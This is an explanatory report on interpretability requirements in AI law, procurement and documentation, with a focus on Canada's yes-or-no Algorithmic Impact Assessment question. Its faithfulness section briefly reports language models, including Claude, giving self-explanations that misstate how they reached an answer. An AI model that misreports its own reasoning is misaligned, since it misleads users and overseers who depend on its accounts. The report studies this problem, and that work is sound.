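# Yes-or-no interpretability requirements in AI regulation, procurement and model documentation

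## What interpretability means and why it comes in degrees

Interpretability is the extent to which a given person can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model works, or why it produced a particular output. It became a concern in law and purchasing because developers fit most current models to data instead of writing them by hand. The resulting model is a set of numbers, perhaps a dozen in a small model and many billions in a large one, which may mean little to the people who have to rely on it. Legislators, purchasers and developers therefore record, in laws, forms and model documents, whether a system is interpretable. Often they can record only a yes or a no, and whoever fills in the form sometimes bases the answer on the model's architecture, meaning the type of model, such as a logistic regression, a decision tree or a neural network.

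Explainability and transparency overlap with interpretability. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give people reasons for a model's outputs, often by running a separate method on the finished model to produce what is called a post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns what information about a system its developer or user releases, and to whom. A system can have one of these three properties without another. For example, a company could publish every number inside a neural network without helping readers understand why the network refused a loan.

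Official texts define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US framework now under revision, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which accompanies its treaty on AI, reverses these meanings. It also treats both as aspects of transparency, whereas NIST lists all three as distinct characteristics. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as an umbrella term. So a supplier who truthfully answers "yes, interpretable" under one text may have shown what another text calls explainability.

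### What there is to understand

A person can understand the whole model, one of its outputs, or the process that produced it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call understanding the whole model "global" and understanding a single decision "local". A scientist looking for the features that govern how galaxies form needs global understanding, as does someone checking a model for bias. A person whose loan application was rejected needs local understanding.

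Understanding the development process means knowing where the training data came from, what the engineers assumed and how they tested the result. The Council of Europe includes all of this under transparency. It is easy to overlook because examining a finished model will not reveal, for example, which hospital's patients supplied the data.

Knowing one of these does not mean knowing the others. A common post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. For an image, the result may be a map of the pixels that mattered most. Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that such a map holds only locally, so moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

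### Several senses of one word

Lipton's main target was the habit of calling linear models interpretable and neural networks not, without saying what the word meant. He separated three ways in which a model's workings can be open to a person:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every step to the output.
- Decomposability: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
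- Algorithmic transparency: the training procedure is well understood, for instance because someone can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

Post-hoc explanation stands apart from all of these, because it may convey something useful without showing how the model works.

Linear models have a clear advantage in algorithmic transparency. But they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs for anyone to hold in mind, and decomposability when engineers have processed the inputs so heavily that no single one means anything. Lipton concluded that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that anyone claiming interpretability should first specify a definition. His argument was conceptual, with no experiment, but later practice supports it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses his three senses,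 and had to cap the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Simulatability can also be measured. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) gave people formulas and multiple-choice questions about the outputs, then recorded how often they answered correctly. That rate is a matter of degree, and it depends on the people who took the test as much as on the formula.

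Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted such tests by how close they come to real use. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the model's help, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. A human-grounded test still uses people but simplifies the task. Lay volunteers might see an explanation and an input and predict the output, or say what would have to change to alter the output. A functionally-grounded test replaces people with a formal proxy, such as the number of inputs a model uses.

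Architecture is one such stand-in. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept stand-ins once someone has validated them on people, but they ask whether all models in the supposedly interpretable classes are equally interpretable. They hypothesize that the answer may depend on factors including the time available (seconds at a bedside, hours in a laboratory) and the user's expertise. Both factors describe the user's situation, so inspecting the model cannot reveal them.

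### Who has to understand

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and disclosures. They sort agents into six roles. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data went into training, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles.

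In their medical scenario, a software company creates a system that suggests diagnoses, doctors operate it, and the patient is the decision-subject. The researchers could not agree on who the executor was. The doctor is responsible for the treatment, but the patient makes the final decision about whether to have it.

Creators and examiners need both explanations and the system's inner details. An examiner investigating a past decision also needs the explanation to match the one the system gave at the time. Executors need explanations but will seldom gain much from the details. Data-subjects never see an output, so they benefit only from disclosure. These groups' interests conflict in some cases. For example, a lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it.

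Tomsett and colleagues called their scheme a first draft and based it on discussions of scenarios, so the exact number of roles, six, matters little. The claim that needs differ by role is much harder to dispute. NIST likewise recommends descriptions that fit the user's role, knowledge and skill. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a list of active pixels does not show.

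### Clear and false explanations

An explanation can suit its audience and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model computed). They consider a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reason.

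Suppose a developer trains a second model to explain the first, using explanations written by people as examples. The second model learns to produce text that resembles what people write, but nothing in its training requires that text to reflect the first model's computation.

Language models that explain their own answers can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the company's model Claude added two numbers, one internal path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But Claude's explanation was that it had used the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reader would find that explanation clear but could not tell from the text that it was false.

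Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model. One such test, erasure, deletes the words the explanation ranks as most important and checks whether the output changes.

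Almost every explanation will fail such a test somewhere, because it simplifies the computation and so loses information. A determined critic can find inputs where it doesn't match the computation. Under a strict yes-or-no standard, every method would count as unfaithful, which wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to report how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and to ask whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

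Recent measurements are consistent with interpretability being a matter of degree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help a second model predict how it will answer related questions. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. But in a driving dilemma from the same study, a model's choice contradicted its stated reasons once the pedestrians' genders were swapped, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on that question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input, and that existing tests of faithfulness mostly ignore this, so the measurements themselves need some caution.

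### A logistic regression with 12 inputs

Consider an invented example. A hospital uses a logistic regression to estimate the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die. The 12 inputs are age, sex, pulse, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood urea, confusion, asthma, heart failure and diabetes. The model multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *b*, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

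*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₂*x*₁₂, and risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

If the weight on asthma is −0.40, a statistician can see at once that asthma multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.40), or about 0.67, whatever the other inputs are. But its effect on the risk of death depends on those inputs. Asthma lowers the estimated risk from 23% to 17% for a patient whose total would otherwise be −1.2, and from 1.8% to 1.2% for one whose total would otherwise be −4.

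A nurse on a busy ward will not do this arithmetic, and the patient probably has neither the formula nor the training. Both also have different questions from the statistician and know different things.

| Question | Statistician | Nurse | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do the inputs produce a score? | Yes, from the formula | In outline, with a list of inputs and directions | In outline, with a plain account |
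| Why did this patient score 17%? | Yes, term by term | Yes, if the screen shows the largest terms | Only if someone explains them |
| Why does asthma lower the score? | Not from the formula | Perhaps, from knowing how the ward treats asthma | Unlikely |
| Is the asthma entry correct? | No | Often, from the chart | Often, from their own history |
| Did the developers test the model on similar patients? | Only with the development records | Only with the development records | Only with the development records |

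The asthma row comes from a real case described by Lipton, in which a model built by Caruana and colleagues assigned a lower risk of death from pneumonia to patients who also had asthma. The data did show this pattern, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. A statistician can report the negative weight precisely and still miss this problem, which a nurse who knows the ward's routine might spot immediately. Weights can also change with the choice of inputs. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

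An official who looked only at the architecture would write "interpretable: yes" for every cell of that table.

### The checkbox and the case for it

A checkbox requirement takes a single yes-or-no answer for the whole system, covering the model, its individual outputs and its development. It doesn't specify who should be able to understand the system, and it requires no evidence. The alternative is graded evidence, a disclosure that states what people understand about the system, who those people are, how their understanding was tested and how strong the result was.

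The Council of Europe describes transparency as "a question of degree" when a system's workings are hard to access. An agency may still add a yes-or-no requirement when it turns a text like this into a form.

Institutions have decent reasons for using checkboxes, the most obvious being the time and money they save. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that even simple experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found that researchers in that field rarely test explanations with real users on real tasks because this is slow. If specialists rarely run such tests, a purchasing office with many bids to review is unlikely to. The newsletter Stress Testing Reality suggests that NIST simplified its definitions for a related reason, so that companies without deep expertise could follow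 them. This is a commentator's interpretation, though a believable one.

A single question also makes bids comparable, whereas one supplier's study of nurses can't be compared directly with another's study of auditors. It gives an enforcer something definite to check, too, while a vague duty is hard to comply with or enforce. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Grady complained in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* that it required users to be able to "interpret" a system's output without specifying what that meant or how a provider could demonstrate it. Grady distinguished interpretability from explainability largely by architecture, with a single decision tree on one side and a random forest (a large collection of such trees) on the other, which is at least a distinction anyone can apply.

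However, yes-or-no answers are less useful for comparison and enforcement if the form doesn't define its terms. If one supplier ticks the box using NIST's definition and another uses the Council of Europe's, the purchaser can't meaningfully compare their answers, and an enforcer would struggle to show that either was false. The question is more reliable as a way to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, and screening these out quickly leaves more time for the rest.

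A yes-or-no test result is also acceptable. A hospital has to decide whether to buy the software, and it could reasonably require that nurses correctly predict the model's output in, say, eight cases out of ten. The result is pass or fail, but the requirement specifies an audience and is judged on evidence, so it is not a checkbox in the sense defined above.

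## Canada's yes-or-no question on government algorithms

Canada's federal departments must answer a yes-or-no question about interpretability before they start using an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management policy for the whole federal government, requires this in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a set of binding rules that dates from 2019. The Directive covers any system, tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision about someone, or a related assessment. Administrative decisions affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit or may enter the country. Systems still being tested are exempt. The Directive's stated aims include "interpretable" decisions, but the word is not in its list of definitions.

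The assistant deputy minister in charge of a program, or someone the department's head names instead, must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before the system goes live. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for version 0.10.0, which was still online in March 2025, the questionnaire had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes. The Secretariat recommends that a team with mixed expertise fill it in at the start of design and again before launch.

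In that version, two questions concerned the algorithm itself. One was whether it would be a trade secret. The other had the department confirm or deny the statement "The algorithmic process will be difficult to interpret or to explain". This is a checkbox in the sense defined earlier, since it doesn't specify who has to interpret the process. Because of the "or", a department should strictly answer "Yes" if either interpreting or explaining is difficult. Departments attach no evidence to their answer, but they should be ready to supply documents on request.

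### How answers become an impact level

Each answer carries points. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, one version had 51 risk questions, which produced a raw impact score of up to 126. Another 34 questions, about safeguards such as audit trails and appeals, produced a mitigation score of up to 46. A department that earned at least 80% of the mitigation points could deduct 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, set an impact level from I to IV.

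The level determines what the department must do. The table lists the main duties in the Directive as the Secretariat amended it in April 2023, the version that applied to the Employment Insurance example below.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, with a published review or summary | As level II | At least two experts, with a published review or summary |
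| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of how the system works | As level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | As level III |
| Explanation | A general account of common results, published | An individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
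| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. For the mitigation questions this is cautious, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for the difficulty question the lowest-scoring answer is "No", so readers can't tell whether a department that answered "No" studied the model and found it easy to interpret or simply didn't know.

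### The Employment Insurance assessment

Employment Insurance is Canada's main benefit for people who lose their jobs. Officers sometimes have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives, such as an employer's electronic records. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, new information had created about 300,000 recalculation tasks a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The program could then close the tasks that the model marked "no change" and send officers those more likely to change the rate. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the assessment's release date as 16 April 2024 and includes "random forest" among its keywords.

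A random forest is a collection of many decision trees, often hundreds. Each tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether reported earnings changed by more than a certain amount or whether the claim is still active, until it reaches an answer. The developer trains each tree on a different random sample of past cases and makes only a random subset of the inputs available for each test, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest returns the category that most of the trees predict.

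Forests often predict better than single trees, but they are much harder to follow. A person could trace one claim through one tree in a minute or so. In a forest of 500 trees with ten tests on each path, the same person would have to work through 5,000 tests and would end up with a count of votes. Such a forest clearly fails Lipton's standard of simulatability.

The department answered "No" to the difficulty question and received 0 points. It also answered "No" to a question in the mitigation part about whether the system could produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. The raw score was 30, with 18 points from questions about data and none from questions about the algorithm. The mitigation score was 29, short of the 37 needed for the deduction, and the result was level I.

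How much would a "Yes" to the difficulty question have cost? The Secretariat gave the two algorithm questions a combined maximum of 6 points, which makes 3 each if they carry equal weight. In the notes to a public copy of the tool's source code, the Government of Canada illustrates the scoring with a question on which "Yes" carries 3 points and "No" carries 0, though without identifying the question. So 3 is an inference, but a fairly safe one. It gives:

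- Answer "No": 30 / 126 = 23.8%, level I
- Answer "Yes": 33 / 126 = 26.2%, level II

One answer therefore probably decided the level. If "Yes" was worth only 2 points, the score would have been 25.4%, which falls in the gap between the two published ranges. At level II, the department would have had to have an expert review the system, publish at least a summary of the review, analyse the system's effects by gender and other characteristics, and post a plain-language notice. It would also have had to give an individual explanation to anyone whose benefit it denied.

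The score was 1.5 points below the ceiling for level I, so changing any of several other answers might also have pushed it over, such as the department's statement that its clients were not particularly vulnerable. The department could also have answered "Yes" to the difficulty question and stayed at level I by earning eight more mitigation points, since the deduction would have lowered its score from 33 to about 28. The ability to produce reasons would have earned some of those eight points but not all of them, and the department faced no consequence for lacking it.

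The people who fill in the form may not be able to see these margins. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students role-play product teams and complete one of three assessment forms, including version 0.10.0 of Canada's, for an imagined AI video-chat product. Some of those who used the Canadian form could not work out how their answers became points. One suggested that the tool show which alternative answers would lower the score, which would make the scoring easier to understand but also easier to game. The students were not civil servants and had only one 80-minute class, so this is weak evidence about how departments behave.

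### Who could interpret the forest

The department's "No" is easiest to defend if it refers to the people who built the model. They know how the training procedure works, and they can measure which inputs matter most across the whole forest or trace a disputed case through every tree if they have to. The two "No" answers can also be consistent with each other, because staff may be able to explain in general how the forest sorts claims (global understanding, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms) even though the software can't produce reasons for a particular claim (local understanding).

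An officer, by contrast, receives a simple output, one of three categories, without a reason. The department reported that the audit trail records every recommendation and the version of the system behind it, but can't help generate a statement of reasons. It also reported that the key decision points in the system's logic aren't linked to the relevant law or policy. An auditor could use the trail to establish what the model recommended and when, but would need the developers' help to find out why.

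Officers can do the recalculation themselves and compare the results, which is a good substitute for understanding the model. The department has them do this on a random sample of the claims marked "no change". This is probably the best argument for treating the system as low-risk. But the checks are evidence of accuracy, and a department could run the same checks on a model that nobody understood.

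The department said the model is 90% accurate at picking out claims whose benefits stay the same, which could mean two things. If it means that 90% of the claims marked "no change" really are unchanged, then one in ten of the claims the program closes is a mistake. If it means that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, readers can't tell from the figure how many closed claims are mistakes. The department described the worst case as a claimant who was due a higher rate but whose claim the model marked "no change".

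For that claimant, "No" is very hard to defend. An officer will do the recalculation if the claimant inquires about the file, and there is a process for challenging decisions. But at level I the department doesn't have to tell the claimant that an automated system is involved, so the claimant may never think to ask. Even at level I, the Directive requires a published explanation that includes the criteria for evaluating the data and the principal factors behind a decision. Asked on the form to describe those criteria, the department wrote that its performance unit had developed the model with several stakeholders and had applied a random forest to data from the program's production systems. The assessment doesn't list any inputs that make "no change" more or less likely.

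So the answer was true for the developers, doubtful for officers and auditors, and false for claimants. The question did not specify an audience, so an enforcer could not use any of these readings to prove that the department had answered wrongly.

### The same answer for a decision tree

Other published assessments contain the same "No". One, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* and published by the Government of Canada, covers a system for reducing another Employment Insurance backlog. The department reported that the system would replace a human decision, and again said that it was not difficult to interpret or explain.

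The most useful comparison is with the model that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses to sort temporary resident visa applications by complexity and to approve some applicants' eligibility automatically. Officers still screen those applicants for admissibility, and only officers can refuse anyone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's assessment together with a review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency. The reviewers praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree, but also recommended trying more complex models, including random forests. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

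The immigration department decided against random forests partly because it wanted a model it could explain, while the Employment Insurance team used a random forest. Both told the public that their algorithm was not difficult to interpret or explain. Readers can't tell from that answer which type of model each team chose, which is the design choice that someone interested in interpretability would most want to know.

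Using a tree also did not make the visa model understandable to everyone. Reviewers found the model transparent, but the officers who decide the applications can't interpret it because the department deliberately keeps the triage rules from them. This is a sensible way to stop the system's analysis from swaying their decisions.

To find out what applicants understood, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts in September 2025 from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Three of these, with about 5% of the posts, dealt directly with temporary resident visas, and the researchers read and coded them by hand. In these posts, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's experience, including how much money was enough, whether owning property helped, and whether a US visa would speed things up. One poster described a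 friend who was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, despite reporting 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours.

These posts show that the applicants did not know how the department judged them, even with a transparent model and a published assessment. The posts are much weaker evidence about the model. Officers make all the refusals, so confusion over a refusal letter may have nothing to do with the decision tree. People who post on Reddit are also more likely than most to be confused or unhappy.

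### What the AI Register leaves out

In November 2025 the government released its first federal AI Register, a public list of 409 systems in 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all the entries. They counted features such as the intended users and the source of the software, then coded the descriptions for what they included and omitted about data, uncertainty, training and human judgment. The first author did the initial coding and the others discussed and refined it, but the team did not formally measure how far its members agreed.

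About 86% of the systems were for government employees. Many entries listed faster work or better accuracy as expected benefits without mentioning error or uncertainty, and few explained how staff learn to interpret the outputs. The Employment Insurance model is listed as a tool for identifying cases where a recalculation will change nothing. The researchers also noted that few completed impact assessments were visible, and cited a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment.

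That percentage may overstate the problem, because a missing assessment is often not a breach. The Directive applies only to systems that are in use and that make or support administrative decisions. Of the systems on the Register, 44% were still in development, and many others translate documents or search legal databases. The finding about uncertainty is more relevant here, because an official who has to rely on a prediction needs to know how it tends to fail, and neither the Register nor the yes-or-no question reliably provides this information.

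### Free text and graded duties

The difficulty question arguably matters less than this example suggests, because it is one of dozens and the Directive's actual requirements for explanation are elsewhere. In a slide deck on its third review of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2023) acknowledged that criteria for a "meaningful explanation" were missing. The April 2023 text lists what to explain: the system's role, the data and their source, the criteria, the output and how to read it, and the main factors behind the decision. It also specifies an audience, calls for plain language, and requires more at higher impact levels. Graded evidence would require much of this, but the Directive does not require anyone to test whether clients understand the explanation.

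However, the duties depend on the score, which depends in part on the checkbox. A department that says its model is hard to explain may move up a level and have to give individual explanations, when it might otherwise have to give only a general one. This gives departments an incentive to answer "No", and the rule about unknown answers adds to that incentive.

The Secretariat has since revised both the Directive and the questionnaire. The Directive now in force dates from 24 June 2025. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) keeps the yes-or-no difficulty question and the question about producing reasons, but adds free-text items for departments to describe the model and explain why they chose it. In the visa study, Das and colleagues counted only nine of the 65 risk questions as inviting a long answer. That seems low for the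 2025 text, which has about nine free-text prompts just in its section on the reasons for automation.

The checkbox probably also carries less weight now. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page lists a maximum raw score of 169 and nine questions in the algorithm area, worth up to 15 points. If a "Yes" still adds 3 points, it now moves the total by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 before. The ranges for the four levels are unchanged, so a single answer can still determine the level of a system near a boundary.

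Departments can give uninformative answers in free text. The older form already had a box for the criteria and operations, and the Employment Insurance team filled it with the name of an architecture. The Secretariat seems aware of the problem, since its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page lists a guide meant to "improve the consistency and quality of questionnaire responses". The new request to justify the choice of model should be harder to answer with just a name. The Employment Insurance team would have had to explain why it accepted a random forest, while the immigration department could have reported that it had turned down that type of model.

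## Lists of interpretable model types and the proposal to require them

Canada's form leaves each department to judge whether its own algorithm is hard to interpret. A published list of interpretable model types would remove that judgment, because anyone who knew the algorithm's architecture could look up the answer. Researchers in Germany and the data protection regulator in Britain have published such lists. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considered a stronger rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

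### The German and British lists

The German list comes from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a Fraunhofer institute's catalog of checks for developers and auditors, first published in German in 2021. A developer first rates the need for transparency as low, medium or high, and can skip the detailed checks if the rating is low. An untraceable medical diagnosis rates high. A camera that recognises faces at a door rates low, because a guard can check its decision by looking at the face.

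Otherwise, the developer has to document which models the team considered, how it evaluated their interpretability and why it chose the one it did. If that model isn't interpretable, the developer must explain why not. The catalog lists the types that counted as interpretable in July 2021, with no limit on model size: linear and logistic regression with their extensions, decision trees, rule learning, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. Naive Bayes combines the evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent, and k-nearest neighbours bases its prediction on the most similar past cases.

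The British list is part of guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* lists 11 techniques as "broadly interpretable" and four as "broadly 'black box'". A table in *Annexe 2* describes how interpretable each technique is.

| Model type | On the list of Poretschkin and colleagues? | ICO description |
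|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Yes | High, but lower with many inputs |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Good, but less than linear regression |
| Decision tree | Yes | High if kept manageably small |
| Naive Bayes | Yes | High |
| K-nearest neighbours | Yes | More convincing with few inputs |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between two groups) | No | Low |
| Random forest | No | Possibly very low |
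| Neural network | No | Very low |

The ICO's descriptions are graded, and several depend on the model's size. The two columns that summarise them omit both the grading and the size conditions. They still class the random forest in Canada's Employment Insurance system as broadly a black box and the decision tree in the visa system as broadly interpretable, which gives a reader more information than two identical answers of "No".

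Neither list has the force of law. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code. One copy (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020) is dated 20 May 2020. The guidance was still online in July 2026, with a notice that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force. It is unclear from the notice whether the Act changes anything in the guidance, so any legal point in it needs checking against current law.

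Both documents also contain more than a list. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to test explanations on people whose qualifications match those of the expected users, and to record how many took part and what they understood. Such tests provide graded evidence. They also point out that a heat map of blood results might help a doctor but mean nothing to the patient. The ICO tells organisations to consider the type of data and the stakes before choosing a model. The lists cause trouble when someone uses them without the rest of the guidance.

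### How a list goes wrong

Suppose a decision tree asks one yes-or-no question at each level. A tree with *d* levels then has at most 2^*d* end points:

- 3 levels: 2³ = 8 end points
- 20 levels: 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 end points

Both are decision trees, and both appear on the German list. A person could read all eight end points of the small tree in a minute or two. Reading all the end points of the large tree, at ten seconds each, would take about 2,900 hours, or 73 working weeks. Real trees seldom reach the maximum, since each end point needs at least one case from the training data, but no one could understand a tree with even a few thousand.

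Depth does less harm to local understanding. To trace one person's case, a clerk has to answer only 20 questions in the large tree, compared with three in the small one. The large tree could therefore still be of some use to an officer handling a complaint, though few claimants would find a reason with 20 conditions helpful. The ICO warns that excessively deep trees may lose much of both their global and their local explainability.

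A list can also wrongly classify a simple model as a black box. A forest of ten trees with three levels each has at most 80 end points, but it falls in the ICO's black-box column. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) provides a real example. Its method measures interpretability the same way for every type of model, by counting how many inputs the model uses, how many pairs of inputs interact, and how many inputs push the prediction up over part of their range and down over another. The researchers applied it to XGBoost, which builds a large collection of trees one after another, to predict high-ozone days from 72 weather measurements. One resulting model used about five of the 72 inputs, with no interactions. Given one high-ozone day and one ordinary day, it would rank the high-ozone day as riskier about 88%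 of the time. Another model used a single input and reached 80%. Both are ensembles, so they would count as black boxes under a list, but an analyst could draw the single-input model as one curve.

*Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) calls such labels partly subjective because, as Lipton argued, a model's size also affects how interpretable it is. A list could account for size by adding limits, such as "decision trees of up to five levels". This would improve the list, but someone would have to choose the limit, and the right one depends on who will read the tree and how much time they have.

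### Do people use transparent models better?

People might want an interpretable model so that they can rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do this. They asked people recruited online to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a model type on both lists.

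The first experiment had four main groups. Two groups saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw a model with eight. Within each pair, one group saw the model's weights (a "clear" model) and the other saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions nearly always agreed, and they showed every participant all eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

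After ten practice apartments, participants went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had odd layouts. The model added \$350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The three later experiments varied this design.

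| Experiment | People | What changed | Predicting the model's output | Correcting its error on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Best with the clear two-input model | Worse with clear models |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical US prices | Best with the clear two-input model | Worse with clear models |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | Not measured | No significant difference |
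| 4 | 800 | Two-input models only; half the people saw a warning about odd layouts | Not measured | Worse with clear models, but no significant difference after a warning |

So transparency with few inputs gave people simulatability, in Lipton's sense, but did not help them use the model. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although they would have done better on average by just accepting the predictions. Seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct the model when it was badly wrong.

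The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which people busy with the weights fail to notice that the apartment is strange. Experiment 4 supports this explanation, since a one-line warning removed most of the harm. In the first two experiments, people who had just worked out the model's high prediction may also have anchored on it. An unplanned analysis found that people shown the clear eight-input model did worst at predicting its output, following it and estimating the price. Eight inputs is fewer than the 12 in the pneumonia example.

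I would not draw strong conclusions from the error result, because it comes from extreme apartments that the researchers invented. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction. The participants were also laypeople with no stake in the answer. A nurse or loan officer with years of experience might well notice an odd case without a warning.

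The same experiments also support transparency. The researchers could design the three-bathroom apartment only because they could see the \$350,000 weight and work out where the model would fail. An auditor could do the same. In the terms of Tomsett and colleagues, the open model was more useful to examiners than to the people making decisions with it.

Experiment 2 is the team's replication of experiment 1, and there seems to be no direct replication by an independent group. Related studies had broadly similar results. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and watch how a model's prediction and explanation changed. Access to explanations didn't help them predict the model's output on new texts, even when the model was linear, and they did only slightly better than guessing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested explanations of decision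 trees and logistic regressions and found that people assumed things the explanations didn't specify.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin's case for interpretable models starts from a flaw in the alternative, a black box with a post-hoc explanation, and doesn't depend on laypeople using interpretable models well. The explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

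An explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simpler model could rely on race even if COMPAS doesn't. COMPAS might still treat groups unequally, but the simpler model can't establish how.

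Other explanations leave out too much. A heat map shows which pixels a neural network relied on to label a photograph, but not how it used them. Rudin gives an example in which the heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for a single photograph.

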